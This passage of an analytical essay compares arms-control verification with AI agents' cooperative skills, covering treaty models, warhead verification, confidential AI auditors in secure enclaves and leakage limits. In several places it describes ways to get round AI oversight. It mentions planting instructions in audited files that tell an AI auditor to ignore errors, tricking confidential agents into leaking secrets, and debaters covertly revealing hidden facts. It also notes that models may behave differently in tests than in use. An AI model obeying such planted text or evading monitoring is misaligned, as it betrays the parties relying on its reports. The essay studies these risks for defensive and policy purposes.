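Defenders of cooperative skills can reply that cooperation often depends on coercion. Dafoe and colleagues include coercion among the possible downsides of their own program, but they point out that punishment is often critical to sustaining cooperation. Many people think that parents should be able to restrain a child who runs toward a road, and that a working state needs a monopoly on violence. A rule against every skill that can be used to coerce would stop agents from enforcing contracts as well as from blackmailing people.

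Even vulnerability to extortion can help agents learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents against varied partners until the agents learned to adapt to a partner during a game. This left them open to extortion, but when two such agents pressured each other, they learned to cooperate. The result depends on both agents being able to push back, so it is less reassuring for a person facing a more capable agent.

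The reply shows that a skill's coercive uses are not enough reason to reject it, but it does not show how much of the skill developers should build. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* favors carefully calibrated punishments over a general trait such as vengefulness. In the secret-test example, a penalty a little above 19 is enough to deter cheating when there are seven inspections a year. An agent that could inflict a penalty of 100 would add little to deterrence, but it could demand about five times as much from an innocent party. With better monitoring, smaller penalties are enough, so in this respect monitoring is safer to advance than the power to punish.

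The reply also assumes that whoever punishes has acceptable goals. Courts can correct unfair enforcement of a contract, but they may not be able to correct a powerful AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. *Back-fire Risks* treats essentially all abilities to influence others as dual-use, and recommends great care in advancing them until researchers are confident of solving the problem of unintended goals. It also advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before starting work that might increase risks, because they often cannot undo its publication.

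## The view that verification tools were never harmless

Governments have often treated the tools of verification as dangerous. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, because an inspector who can prove that a country is keeping a treaty can also find out where it is weak. If this is right, the contrast between harmless sensors and dangerous skills is too sharp, and seismic networks are unusually harmless for a verification tool. The paper does not discuss AI agents, so applying its argument to them is an inference.

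During the test ban talks, the Soviet fear that inspectors would spy was partly a fear of this kind. A top secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their online appendix, gave a mainly military explanation. Access to Soviet territory might show the United States more targets and help it destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike.

### When proof gives too much away

Their model has two countries, A and B. B may build weapons, and A wants to know whether it does. In each round, A either offers B a division of whatever they are disputing or stops bargaining and starts a war or an arms race. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs money and may fail. Success is immediately obvious to everyone, but A may not detect a failed attempt.

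While B is closed, A has only its spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and it detects an attempt with probability τc. If B opens up, inspectors or overflights raise that probability to τo. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms in return, which it withdraws if it catches B cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal without inspections is possible exactly when:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

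The example below uses invented numbers. Coe and Vaynman set the value of each round at 1, but here it is 10, so all future rounds together are worth 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 2 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed | 0.1 |
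| WnB | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed | 80 |
| VpB | What B can expect if A catches it and ends the deal | 30 |
| S | What the two countries together gain from keeping the deal | 10 |

Without a deal, A responds to B's arming with an arms race that leaves A with 60 and B with 30. The race wastes the other 10, which is the S that a deal would save.

The right side of the formula is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt reduces B's payoff by 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of raising its prospects from 30 to 80, so the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 2.5. The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating. B forfeits its reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and A notices, which has a combined probability of 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 percent. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 × 10 = 1.71. That is less than 2.5, so B would cheat and A will not sign. To deter B, A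 would need about a 20 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt.

The amount of detection a treaty needs depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a country that already has a hundred. In the example, if arming raised B's prospects only to 70, the temptation would fall to 1.6 and a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough.

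B can also solve the problem by letting inspectors in. If they learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, and detection would never have to be perfect. But inspectors who see a base also see how to attack it. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two conditions. One is the formula above, with τo in place of τc and with punishments that reflect what A has learned. The other is:

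1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

WoA is what A can expect from a conflict that it starts while B is open, and VcB is what B can expect after the deal has collapsed and it has closed again. A's best way to leave the deal is to attack while its information is fresh, and B's is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal survives only if its total value is enough to give each country at least what it would get by leaving. With the example's numbers (the 1 becomes 10, and the right side becomes 100), the condition holds as long as A expects no more than about 67 from attacking. It expected 60 before the inspections.

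Now suppose that inspections are either discreet or leaky. With discreet inspections, every extra 10 points of detection shifts 2 points from B's prospects in a conflict to A's. With leaky ones, it shifts 8 points, until B's prospects reach zero.

| Chance of detection | Discreet: is B deterred from cheating? | Discreet: does A leave B alone? | Leaky: is B deterred from cheating? | Leaky: does A leave B alone? |
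|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 30% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Discreet inspections support a deal if the chance of detection is between about 23 and 46 percent. Leaky inspections never support one, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race. Between about 19 and 53 percent, leaky inspections fail in two ways. At 30 percent, for example, A could expect 76 from attacking, so it would rather attack than keep the deal. It would also want so large a share for holding back that it could not offer B enough to make honesty worthwhile.

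### Palaces, empty cupboards and cereal

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three very different rivalries. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, planning to resume them when sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his life. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

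In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discussed the danger that the inspectors posed to the regime, which supports this reading. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided. But this assumes that Washington would have settled for proof of disarmament, and by their own account it was also trying to overthrow Saddam.

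Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so ordinary spying was enough to check the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which did not provide for inspections. Aircraft limits would have been harder to check, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspections had already worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them at home. The Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers worried that even a friend like France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it saw how little Britain had.

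Cold War arms control had both failures and successes. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and demanded inspections that, according to one senior official, the United States itself could hardly have accepted. By the SALT I agreement of 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. They dropped inspections and agreed to limit launchers, which were visible in photographs, instead of the missiles inside them.

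The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. These traveled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban, and the United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realized that the Soviets could demand the same. Critics within the government called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gate of only one factory on each side. The chief of the Soviet General Staff complained that inspectors would see how disorganized the army was. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country.

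The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. Their evidence is strongest where officials explicitly wrote down the fear, as the Admiralty did.

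### Two questions about a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspection reveals. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks, while inspecting a drone factory may reveal a good deal about the country's whole industry.

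Inspectors have to look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and that scrutiny is dangerous for the inspected state if the technology is also highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. Five cases combine low distinguishability with high integration, which they call the "dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements on these technologies, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but it has few uses, which helps explain why countries accepted intrusive inspections of their reactors.

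Vaynman and Volpe think SALT I became possible partly because military missiles came to look different from space rockets. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two programs apart, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute this more to changes in Soviet rockets and launch sites than to better satellites. Monitoring technology may therefore contribute less to a treaty than it seems to.

Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not technologies that only support other systems. To place verification tools on the two variables, one has to extend the scheme by asking whether an outsider could tell a use that reassures a rival from one that threatens it.

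| Tool | Can an outsider tell the uses apart? | How widely does it reach? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites before 1970 | Fairly easily | A few missions | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Satellites since 1970 | Hardly | Most of the armed forces and much of the economy | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Seismometers | Hardly, since one record serves treaty monitoring and intelligence | A few uses | Inference |
| Inspectors | Hardly, as in Iraq | As far as the secrets of the site they visit | Inference |
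| General reasoning in AI | Hardly | Nearly everywhere | Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI, extended |

Seismometers, like nuclear technology, have uses that are hard to separate, but there are few of them, so nobody loses much by tolerating a seismic station. The threat an inspector poses depends on where he goes. At a power plant he is little more threatening than a seismometer, but in Saddam Hussein's bedroom he could learn things useful to an assassin.

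Satellites and general reasoning both combine low distinguishability with high integration. This is the best evidence for the view that the contrast is overdrawn, because satellites did more for arms control during the Cold War than any other tool, even though nobody could separate their helpful uses from their harmful ones. If low distinguishability and high integration were reason enough to reject a technology, they would have ruled out the satellites used to verify SALT I.

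The comparison is limited, though, because the two variables predict how hard it will be for states to agree to restrict a technology, not how much damage it can do. Even a nuclear weapon counts as a niche product. Satellites and general reasoning fall in the same corner, but this means only that both are hard to police.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for the same reasons, since the signs of a system's purpose lie deep in its software, where no government will want a rival looking. They suggest that states regulate what AI systems do instead of who has them. But states would then discover a violation only after the damage. Although they write about agreements between governments, a developer who worries about an agent's bargaining skills faces a similar choice between limiting the skill and watching how the agent uses it.

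### Counting missiles and aiming at them

The use of satellites for targeting is well documented. A photograph that shows how many silos a country has also shows where they are. As satellites improved, the United States used them to support precision strikes as well as to keep watch. In 1982, according to a CIA assessment that Vaynman and Volpe quote, the Soviet military was relying more and more on its newer space systems for intelligence, navigation and "targeting data".

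Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this out. In the model, only B's openness gives A a military advantage, so A's own satellites just make deals easier. The two superpowers could tolerate each other's satellites partly because they also had submarines and mobile missiles, not just silos. These could still strike back after a surprise attack, since nobody could find them all. Strategists call this a second-strike capability.

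That protection may be weakening. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, warns that new sensors and analysis of very large data sets may make mobile missiles and submarines detectable, so that states could no longer be sure of retaliating. Suppose B has 100 mobile missiles and A can destroy nine in ten of those it finds. If A's sensors find half of them, 55 survive an attack. If they find 95, only about 14 or 15 do. The same improvement would make it far easier to check a limit on mobile missiles without inspectors, an ability the INF negotiators lacked. Better monitoring therefore also improves the chance of disarming the enemy, because both depend on finding the missiles.

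Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always help arms control. She thinks the effect depends partly on how a technology changes what states can see on their own and what they can hide. It also depends on whether the monitoring country can show that it controls the information it collects.

Satellite images are also no longer available only to the great powers. According to the newsletter article *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming*, anyone could watch American forces gather in the Middle East in 2026 before the United States struck Iran. Wide access lets small countries check on large ones, but it also gives targeting information to everyone else.

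### Hardware that reveals less

Defenders of the contrast can reply that these dangers come from careless design. The INF Treaty offers an early example of more careful design. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the container, so inspectors could confirm that a missile was an SS-25 without learning its design. Some suspicion remained, and the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreed size.

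In the earlier example's terms, the scanner turned leaky inspections into discreet ones. Daley calls the underlying property filterability and proposes it as a requirement for any agreement on AI. A filterable system separates the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on, so it doesn't have to trust a promise that inspectors will ignore what they see.

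A method for checking nuclear warheads comes closest to this ideal. Past treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, partly because inspecting a warhead could give away its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device the team built to compare a warhead with a reference copy, which inspectors could take from a randomly chosen deployed missile. The device fires a pulse of neutrons through the object and records when they reach a detector on the other side. Faster neutrons arrive first, and uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, absorbs neutrons of particular speeds.

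A full record of arrival times would reveal much about the warhead, so the device counts neutrons only in two short windows. In the first, between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse, uranium-235 absorbs many of them. In the second, between 95 and 105 microseconds, uranium has no such effect. Inspectors see the two counts and divide the first by the second. More uranium-235 gives a lower ratio.

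Even that ratio could reveal something about how much uranium a warhead contains, so the host country also puts a foil of enriched uranium in the beam and keeps its thickness secret. A low ratio might then come from a thick foil and a thin warhead, or from a thin foil and a thick warhead. Since the same foil stays in place for both measurements, a genuine warhead still matches the reference copy.

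Kowitt and colleagues tested the device with a plate of highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235, as the fake. The genuine plate gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008, and the fake gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The gap is six times the combined uncertainty, so chance would produce it about once in a billion trials. Measurements of the genuine plate on two different days gave 0.372 and 0.374. The ratios also matched those from a digital instrument that recorded the full spectrum for comparison.

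The inspected country still has to believe that the device does nothing else. A modern chip has millions of parts too small to check, so Kowitt and colleagues used no digital processor or software. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each big enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. They also suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the equipment and the inspected country destroys all but two in testing. For n copies, they put the chance that a rigged copy escapes notice at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten. That is the chance that both surviving copies are rigged if two of the ten were rigged. If only one of the ten were rigged, it would survive one time in five, and the inspected country would have to catch it in some other way.

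Kowitt and colleagues tested simple metal plates in a laboratory, not plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They left out measurements from days when the neutron source was unstable, and they have not worked out how to certify the parts. No state has yet tried to verify, under an arms control agreement, that another state has dismantled its warheads. But the experiment shows that a device can settle one sensitive question while physically discarding the rest of the evidence.

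Daley is less confident that the method will spread. He writes that it is still conjecture whether monitoring of the chips that train AI models can be filterable against a hostile government, although experiments have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. A long series of individually harmless reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the reports until it has better tools to analyze them. No agreed device can limit what a country's own intelligence services find out.

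He also describes a vicious circle. A country that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's hawks then demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid. A better monitoring instrument can therefore leave less room for agreement, because it also lets the rival infer more from whatever data it collects.

### How much of the contrast survives

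Verification tools are not harmless. Iraq, interwar Britain and both superpowers refused inspections that would have helped prove their good faith, because they expected a rival or even an ally to exploit what the inspectors saw. A developer who rejects a cooperative skill merely because it has a hostile use therefore cannot point to arms control as the safe alternative.

The remaining difference is between narrow tools and general ones. Kowitt's device can limit what it reveals because both sides know in advance the question it must answer, whether two objects match, and engineers can build a machine that cannot answer anything else. General reasoning and theory of mind are useful to an agent because nobody knows in advance what will come up in a negotiation, so restricting them to a list of permitted outputs would remove much of their value. This is an inference from how the devices work,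 since neither Kowitt and colleagues nor Daley compares them with an agent's skills.

Some cooperative abilities are closer to the narrow kind. An agent that can prove its owner's budget covers the asking price needs to disclose nothing else, so the other trader learns as little as an inspector reading two neutron counts. A general skill at reading people is more like a reconnaissance satellite. A country can X-ray a warhead-inspection device before letting it near a bomb, but it can't control what a rival's satellite photographs or who studies the pictures. Ben likewise can't open Ana's agent to check which of his worries it has noticed, or stop it from using them when the price comes up.

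## The view that the lesson applies to tools

Kowitt's device answers one question by reading secret material, reporting an agreed answer and forgetting the rest. Some researchers hope to build AI systems that could do the same for almost any question. On this view, the history of the test ban is a good reason to build shared tools like these, but no reason to make AI agents better at reading and persuading the people they deal with.

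Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the fullest case for such tools. It has not contrasted them with agents' skills, and its proposals include AI delegates that would bargain for their owners. The claim that the arms control precedent favors the tools over the delegates is an inference from Forethought's work and the distinction Dafoe and colleagues drew between tools and agents.

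### Getting the order right

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can speed up some useful AI applications by months or even years. Suppose that AI that can hide a forbidden training run arrives in March, and AI that can detect one arrives in June. For three months, rivals who want to limit training cannot check each other. Speeding up the detection tool by four months closes the gap. Anyone can start working on that alone, whereas delaying the hiding tool may require many developers to agree.

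The applications that Forethought wants sooner include AI arms inspectors that could be trusted not to leak what they see. The Soviet government feared that human inspectors would leak. Harack (2026) points out another advantage in *AI Verification*, that both sides can examine an AI inspector's code byte by byte.

Forethought's later article *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools, starting with those that seem most achievable. The early ones would interview the members of a group and draft a position that all of them could accept, or settle contract disputes cheaply. Another would compare a public body's statements with its internal records. Forethought thinks better oversight could have prevented the scandal over the Horizon computer system, in which the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people. The last and hardest tool, confidential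 monitoring, is the closest to arms control verification.

### How a confidential audit would work

Suppose organization A wants to convince organization B that it is keeping a deal, without showing B its files. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. A gives the auditor all its data. The auditor reads the data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and writes a report that answers the questions and states how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. A and B both receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete A's data.

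B therefore submits only questions and never sees a file. But the auditor sees everything, unlike Kowitt's device, which never recorded the warhead's full spectrum and so had nothing to delete. A has to trust that nothing else gets out, while B has to trust that the files were genuine and complete and that the auditor judged them well.

In the simplest version, both sides trust the company that runs the auditor. Forethought hopes hardware could eventually replace this trust. The usual candidate is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes.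 Before sending any data, each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, makes sure the statement is new, and confirms that the hash matches the software it agreed to.

Neither party has to take the other's word, but the guarantee fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its keys. The enclaves in wide use come from companies such as Intel and AMD, so a Chinese government relying on one would have to trust an American firm. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design meant to avoid that dependence. The inspecting side holds only hashes, and a secure environment releases findings in a format agreed in advance. The two sides repeat computations and cross-check the results, so the only components they both have to trust are analog ones simple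 enough to inspect, as in Kowitt's circuit.

A hash also shows only which auditor ran. If the auditor is a large AI model, both sides can confirm that they are using the same copy and still be wrong about how it will behave.

### What the prototypes have managed

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) reports the most detailed test of an AI auditor. Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The auditor is an AI agent that can list, search and read a private set of files, but can reply to the other side only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The other side's own AI breaks a broad question into simple ones, and may ask around 40 of them.

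Rowstron tried this on 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as secret. He asked the auditor two questions about each paper: whether the code did what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it. The auditor answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and when Rowstron looked into the other five, its doubts seemed justified. He then paired each set of code with the wrong paper, and all 42 answers were no. The auditor had also noticed that Rowstron's draft described a limit on questions that was missing from an early version of his own code.

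It did less well on matters of judgement. Three more questions asked whether the code was complete, how professional it was, and whether it used cryptography correctly. None of the answers should depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He thought most of the changed answers were borderline. Kowitt's device, by comparison, gave almost the same ratio on two different days. A treaty that depended on whether a laboratory's precautions were "adequate" would require an AI auditor to make the kind of judgement it is worst at.

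Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so he simulated one. The auditor also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so Google's servers received the code it read. Rowstron expects enclaves on the chips that run large models to solve this.

A dishonest owner is harder to deal with, because the files can contain instructions, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron thinks an auditor cannot avoid reading such text, so both sides sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, which leaves lasting evidence of the trick. This might deter a company that fears being sued. But only the owner can decrypt the full audit report, and no court could make a government decrypt it.

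Others have tested parts of the idea in more realistic conditions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model inside an enclave. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and Google could not see their test questions. Harack describes a similar demonstration of mutual privacy by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

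Experiments have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Daley now wants tests of what a rival could learn by asking repeatedly and combining the answers with other data.

Enclaves can also host negotiations. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studies a setting in which an inventor's agent describes an invention to an investor's agent, and the enclave deletes the description if they reach no deal. The inventor's agent can then safely reveal everything, provided it really is in an enclave. But an AI model gets information about its surroundings only from the text it receives, which an impostor could write. The ten models in the study recognized signs of danger but could not reliably confirm that they were safe.

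### What an answer gives away

Limiting an auditor to short answers limits what it can leak. Each reply is one of four permitted options and carries at most 2 bits of information, so the 40 replies in a session carry at most 80. A hostile questioner therefore cannot extract a 256-bit encryption key in one session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits, so A has to ration sessions as well as questions. Some secrets are also small enough to leak in one reply, such as whether a laboratory has started a certain project, which is a single bit.

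A negotiated price can leak even more. Ben would pay up to 25 extra for delivery by Friday, which costs Ana 4. If each tells a neutral AI mediator their figure in confidence and it proposes the midpoint, 14.50, Ana can double the price and subtract her own cost to get 25, Ben's secret limit, even though the mediator disclosed only the deal. The mediator could protect Ben by drawing a price at random between 4 and 25. If the price came out at 12, Ana would learn only that Ben was willing to pay at least 12, and on average each would still gain 10.50.

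Ben also has a reason to lie. If the mediator uses the midpoint and he claims that his limit is 15, the price falls to 9.50 and he gains 15.50. But if Ana also claims that her cost is 16, the mediator finds no deal, and they lose one worth 21. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can entirely remove this temptation without giving up many good deals, and aims only to make lying rarely worthwhile. Seismology does not have this problem because a government's claims do not change the strength of the signal.

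*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes a debater that makes many small changes to its statements. Each change has little effect on the result, but together they can reveal a hidden fact, and longer exchanges leak more. The analysis suggests restricting who can read the transcript, how long the exchange lasts and how precise the answers are.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), several parties give private information to one AI model, and a second model checks whether the answer would expose any of it. Because someone might trick a confidential agent into passing on a secret, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) makes the agent declare every outgoing disclosure, so that the user can at least find out. In a test, the declared text exactly matched the report the agent sent.

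The choice of model matters too. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) have an AI model read genuine private records and certify a claim about them. They warn that someone could tamper with the content of the records to get a misleading certificate, or choose a model whose answers secretly reveal something else.

### What rivals could build together

A rival is more likely to trust a tool that it helped to design. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four kinds of joint work and four ways in which each could backfire:

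| Joint work | Does it speed up AI in general? | Does it help a rival catch up? | Does it expose secrets? | Can a partner do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, such as chip designs or data-center security | Yes, by planting a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Hardly | Hardly | Only by bending standards in its own favor |
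| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Possibly, because it has many uses | Less likely, because everyone shares it | Sometimes | Yes, by misuse or tampering |
| Tests of AI systems | Only indirectly | Yes, by sharing ways to get the most out of a model | Yes, on topics such as cyberattacks | Yes, if it gets access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. They rate verification as easier mainly because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, so it need not create new abilities or uncover new facts. To address the danger of hidden backdoors, they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They based their judgements on reasoning about each area, not on experiments, and did not compare the benefits.

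They did not consider agents' social skills either, but their questions are easy to apply to them. A joint project to make agents more persuasive would give each partner an ability it could use against the other. By this standard, it looks much worse than joint work on verification.

There are several examples of such work from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were failing to agree on inspections, the Americans gave the Soviets basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which contributed to later agreements.

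An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he thinks there will not be two decades to do this for AI. He proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

### Records and rules around agents

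Tools can also make agents safer to deal with without changing their skills. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents. An identity system would tell Ben's agent that it is dealing with Ana's business. Attribution would trace an action to the agent that took it and the person behind that agent, so that someone can be held responsible. Software could enforce a promise by holding Ben's payment until his delivery arrives. If something goes wrong, an incident-reporting system would record it, and a rollback would undo what the agent did.

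With these in place, Ben's agent has less need to work out whether Ana's agent is honest. Dafoe and colleagues had already observed that many ways of making commitments depend on social infrastructure. A good reputation, for example, works like a deposit that a cheat would lose. Part of their program for cooperative capabilities therefore already involves building tools.

But enforceable promises can still start commitment races, and Forethought warns that they could also lock people into choices they are not yet wise enough to make. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open which agreements between agents the law should enforce.

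### The same skills in a different place

The main objection to the tool view is that a good AI intermediary needs most of the abilities that make agents worrying. An auditor must guess what A would want to hide in order to notice that a file is missing, and must recognize deception in order to report that someone tried to mislead it. A mediator needs theory of mind to work out what Ana and Ben each want. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI can help with verification only if it is competent, trustworthy and able to withstand adversaries. But an AI model that can catch a government faking its records probably knows a good deal about how to fake them.

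One reply is that the intermediary's safety comes from limits on its memory and outputs, so researchers can work on those limits without improving the model itself. Rowstron added only an enclosure to a commercial model. This reply is convincing as long as existing models are good enough. But Forethought thinks that the most useful kinds of confidential monitoring may need very high reliability, and that fully neutral AI arbitration is not possible today. Improving models for those jobs could make them better bargainers too. Forethought also suggests benchmarks for automated negotiation, which a developer could use to train a delegate as easily as a mediator.

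Some verification tools need no social skill. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes AI chips with a secure processor that checks each computation against agreed rules. The check happens on the chip, so nobody else receives the data, and an agreed group of parties would have to approve any change to the rules. Unlike a seismograph, which can only record, the processor would also block forbidden computations. A tool can thus act on its own without understanding people, while Rowstron's auditor understands a good deal but can do little more than answer "true" or "false".

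### Price-fixing, crime rings and coups

Forethought warns that people can coordinate for bad ends as well as good ones, and that confidential tools in particular could help companies fix prices, criminals organize and small groups plot coups.

The same verification that makes a treaty hold can harm customers by sustaining a price-fixing agreement. Suppose several firms secretly agree to keep prices high. A member that quietly undercuts the others gains 10 but loses 30 if they find out and retaliate, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above one in three. If that chance is only 20 percent, the agreement will probably fall apart. If the firms all open their sales records to a confidential auditor and the chance rises to 90 percent, the agreement holds. Customers learn nothing, because the auditor deletes the records.

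Forethought gives three reasons for building these tools anyway. The benefits are very large, including helping the rest of society organize against cartels and plotters. Someone will almost certainly build the tools at some point, perhaps with less care. And some of them seem hard to misuse, such as open group discussions run by AI, or widely available software that finds loopholes in an organization's rules.

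These reasons are weakest for confidential monitoring. Forethought does not include it among the tools it calls hard to misuse. Forethought also doubts that the market alone will lead to its adoption, so declining to build it might delay it. The case for building it rests mostly on the size of the benefits, and Forethought considers it an open question whether they outweigh the risks.

Since only the files need to be secret, the parties could publish the questions they put to the auditor, which might help to distinguish treaties from cartels. Two governments could announce that they had asked whether either was training a forbidden AI model, but a cartel could hardly announce that it had asked whether any member was selling below the agreed price. Plotters could still run their own copy of the auditor, but a widely used auditing service could refuse to answer unpublished questions.

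## Whether it matters that the skill belongs to an agent that acts

An AI auditor does nothing until somebody asks it a question, but an agent that bargains for its owner can read the other side's messages, make an offer and sign a deal with nobody watching. The first disagreement about the arms control precedent is whether this difference matters. People who think the precedent applies to agents care mainly about the effect, since a seismograph and a skilled agent can both reduce the doubts that stop parties from agreeing. People who think agents are a different case, or who would apply the precedent only to tools, think the power to act weakens the comparison.

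Agents differ from sensors in four ways, and a developer can change some of them without changing the others. An agent may act on its own conclusions, while officials decide what to do about a seismograph's record. An agent also has behavioral tendencies, it may behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone with a copy can give it a new job. Most of the experiments on these points were not about arms control, so the comparisons with seismographs are inferences.

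### Who decides what happens next

In February 1962, a White House meeting took place after the Soviet test was recorded and before the American announcement. If the analysts had misread the record, somebody at the meeting could have objected.

Agents often have no such pause. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each member of a group of 4, 8 or 16 people had an AI assistant, and the assistants handled a shared food order or lodging booking. One person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Among runs that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the assistant that placed the order or booking in 94 to 99 percent, but it arrived before that assistant committed in only 47 to 67 percent. The result honored the request in 56 to 68 percent of the runs where it arrived in time and in 19 to 36 percent of the others.

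The researchers then reran the failures with a software check that blocked the checkout until the assistant had read its messages. This forced pause corrected many of the failures caused by haste. With Claude Opus 5, the assistant honored the request in 73 percent of reruns with the check and 46 percent without it. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent.

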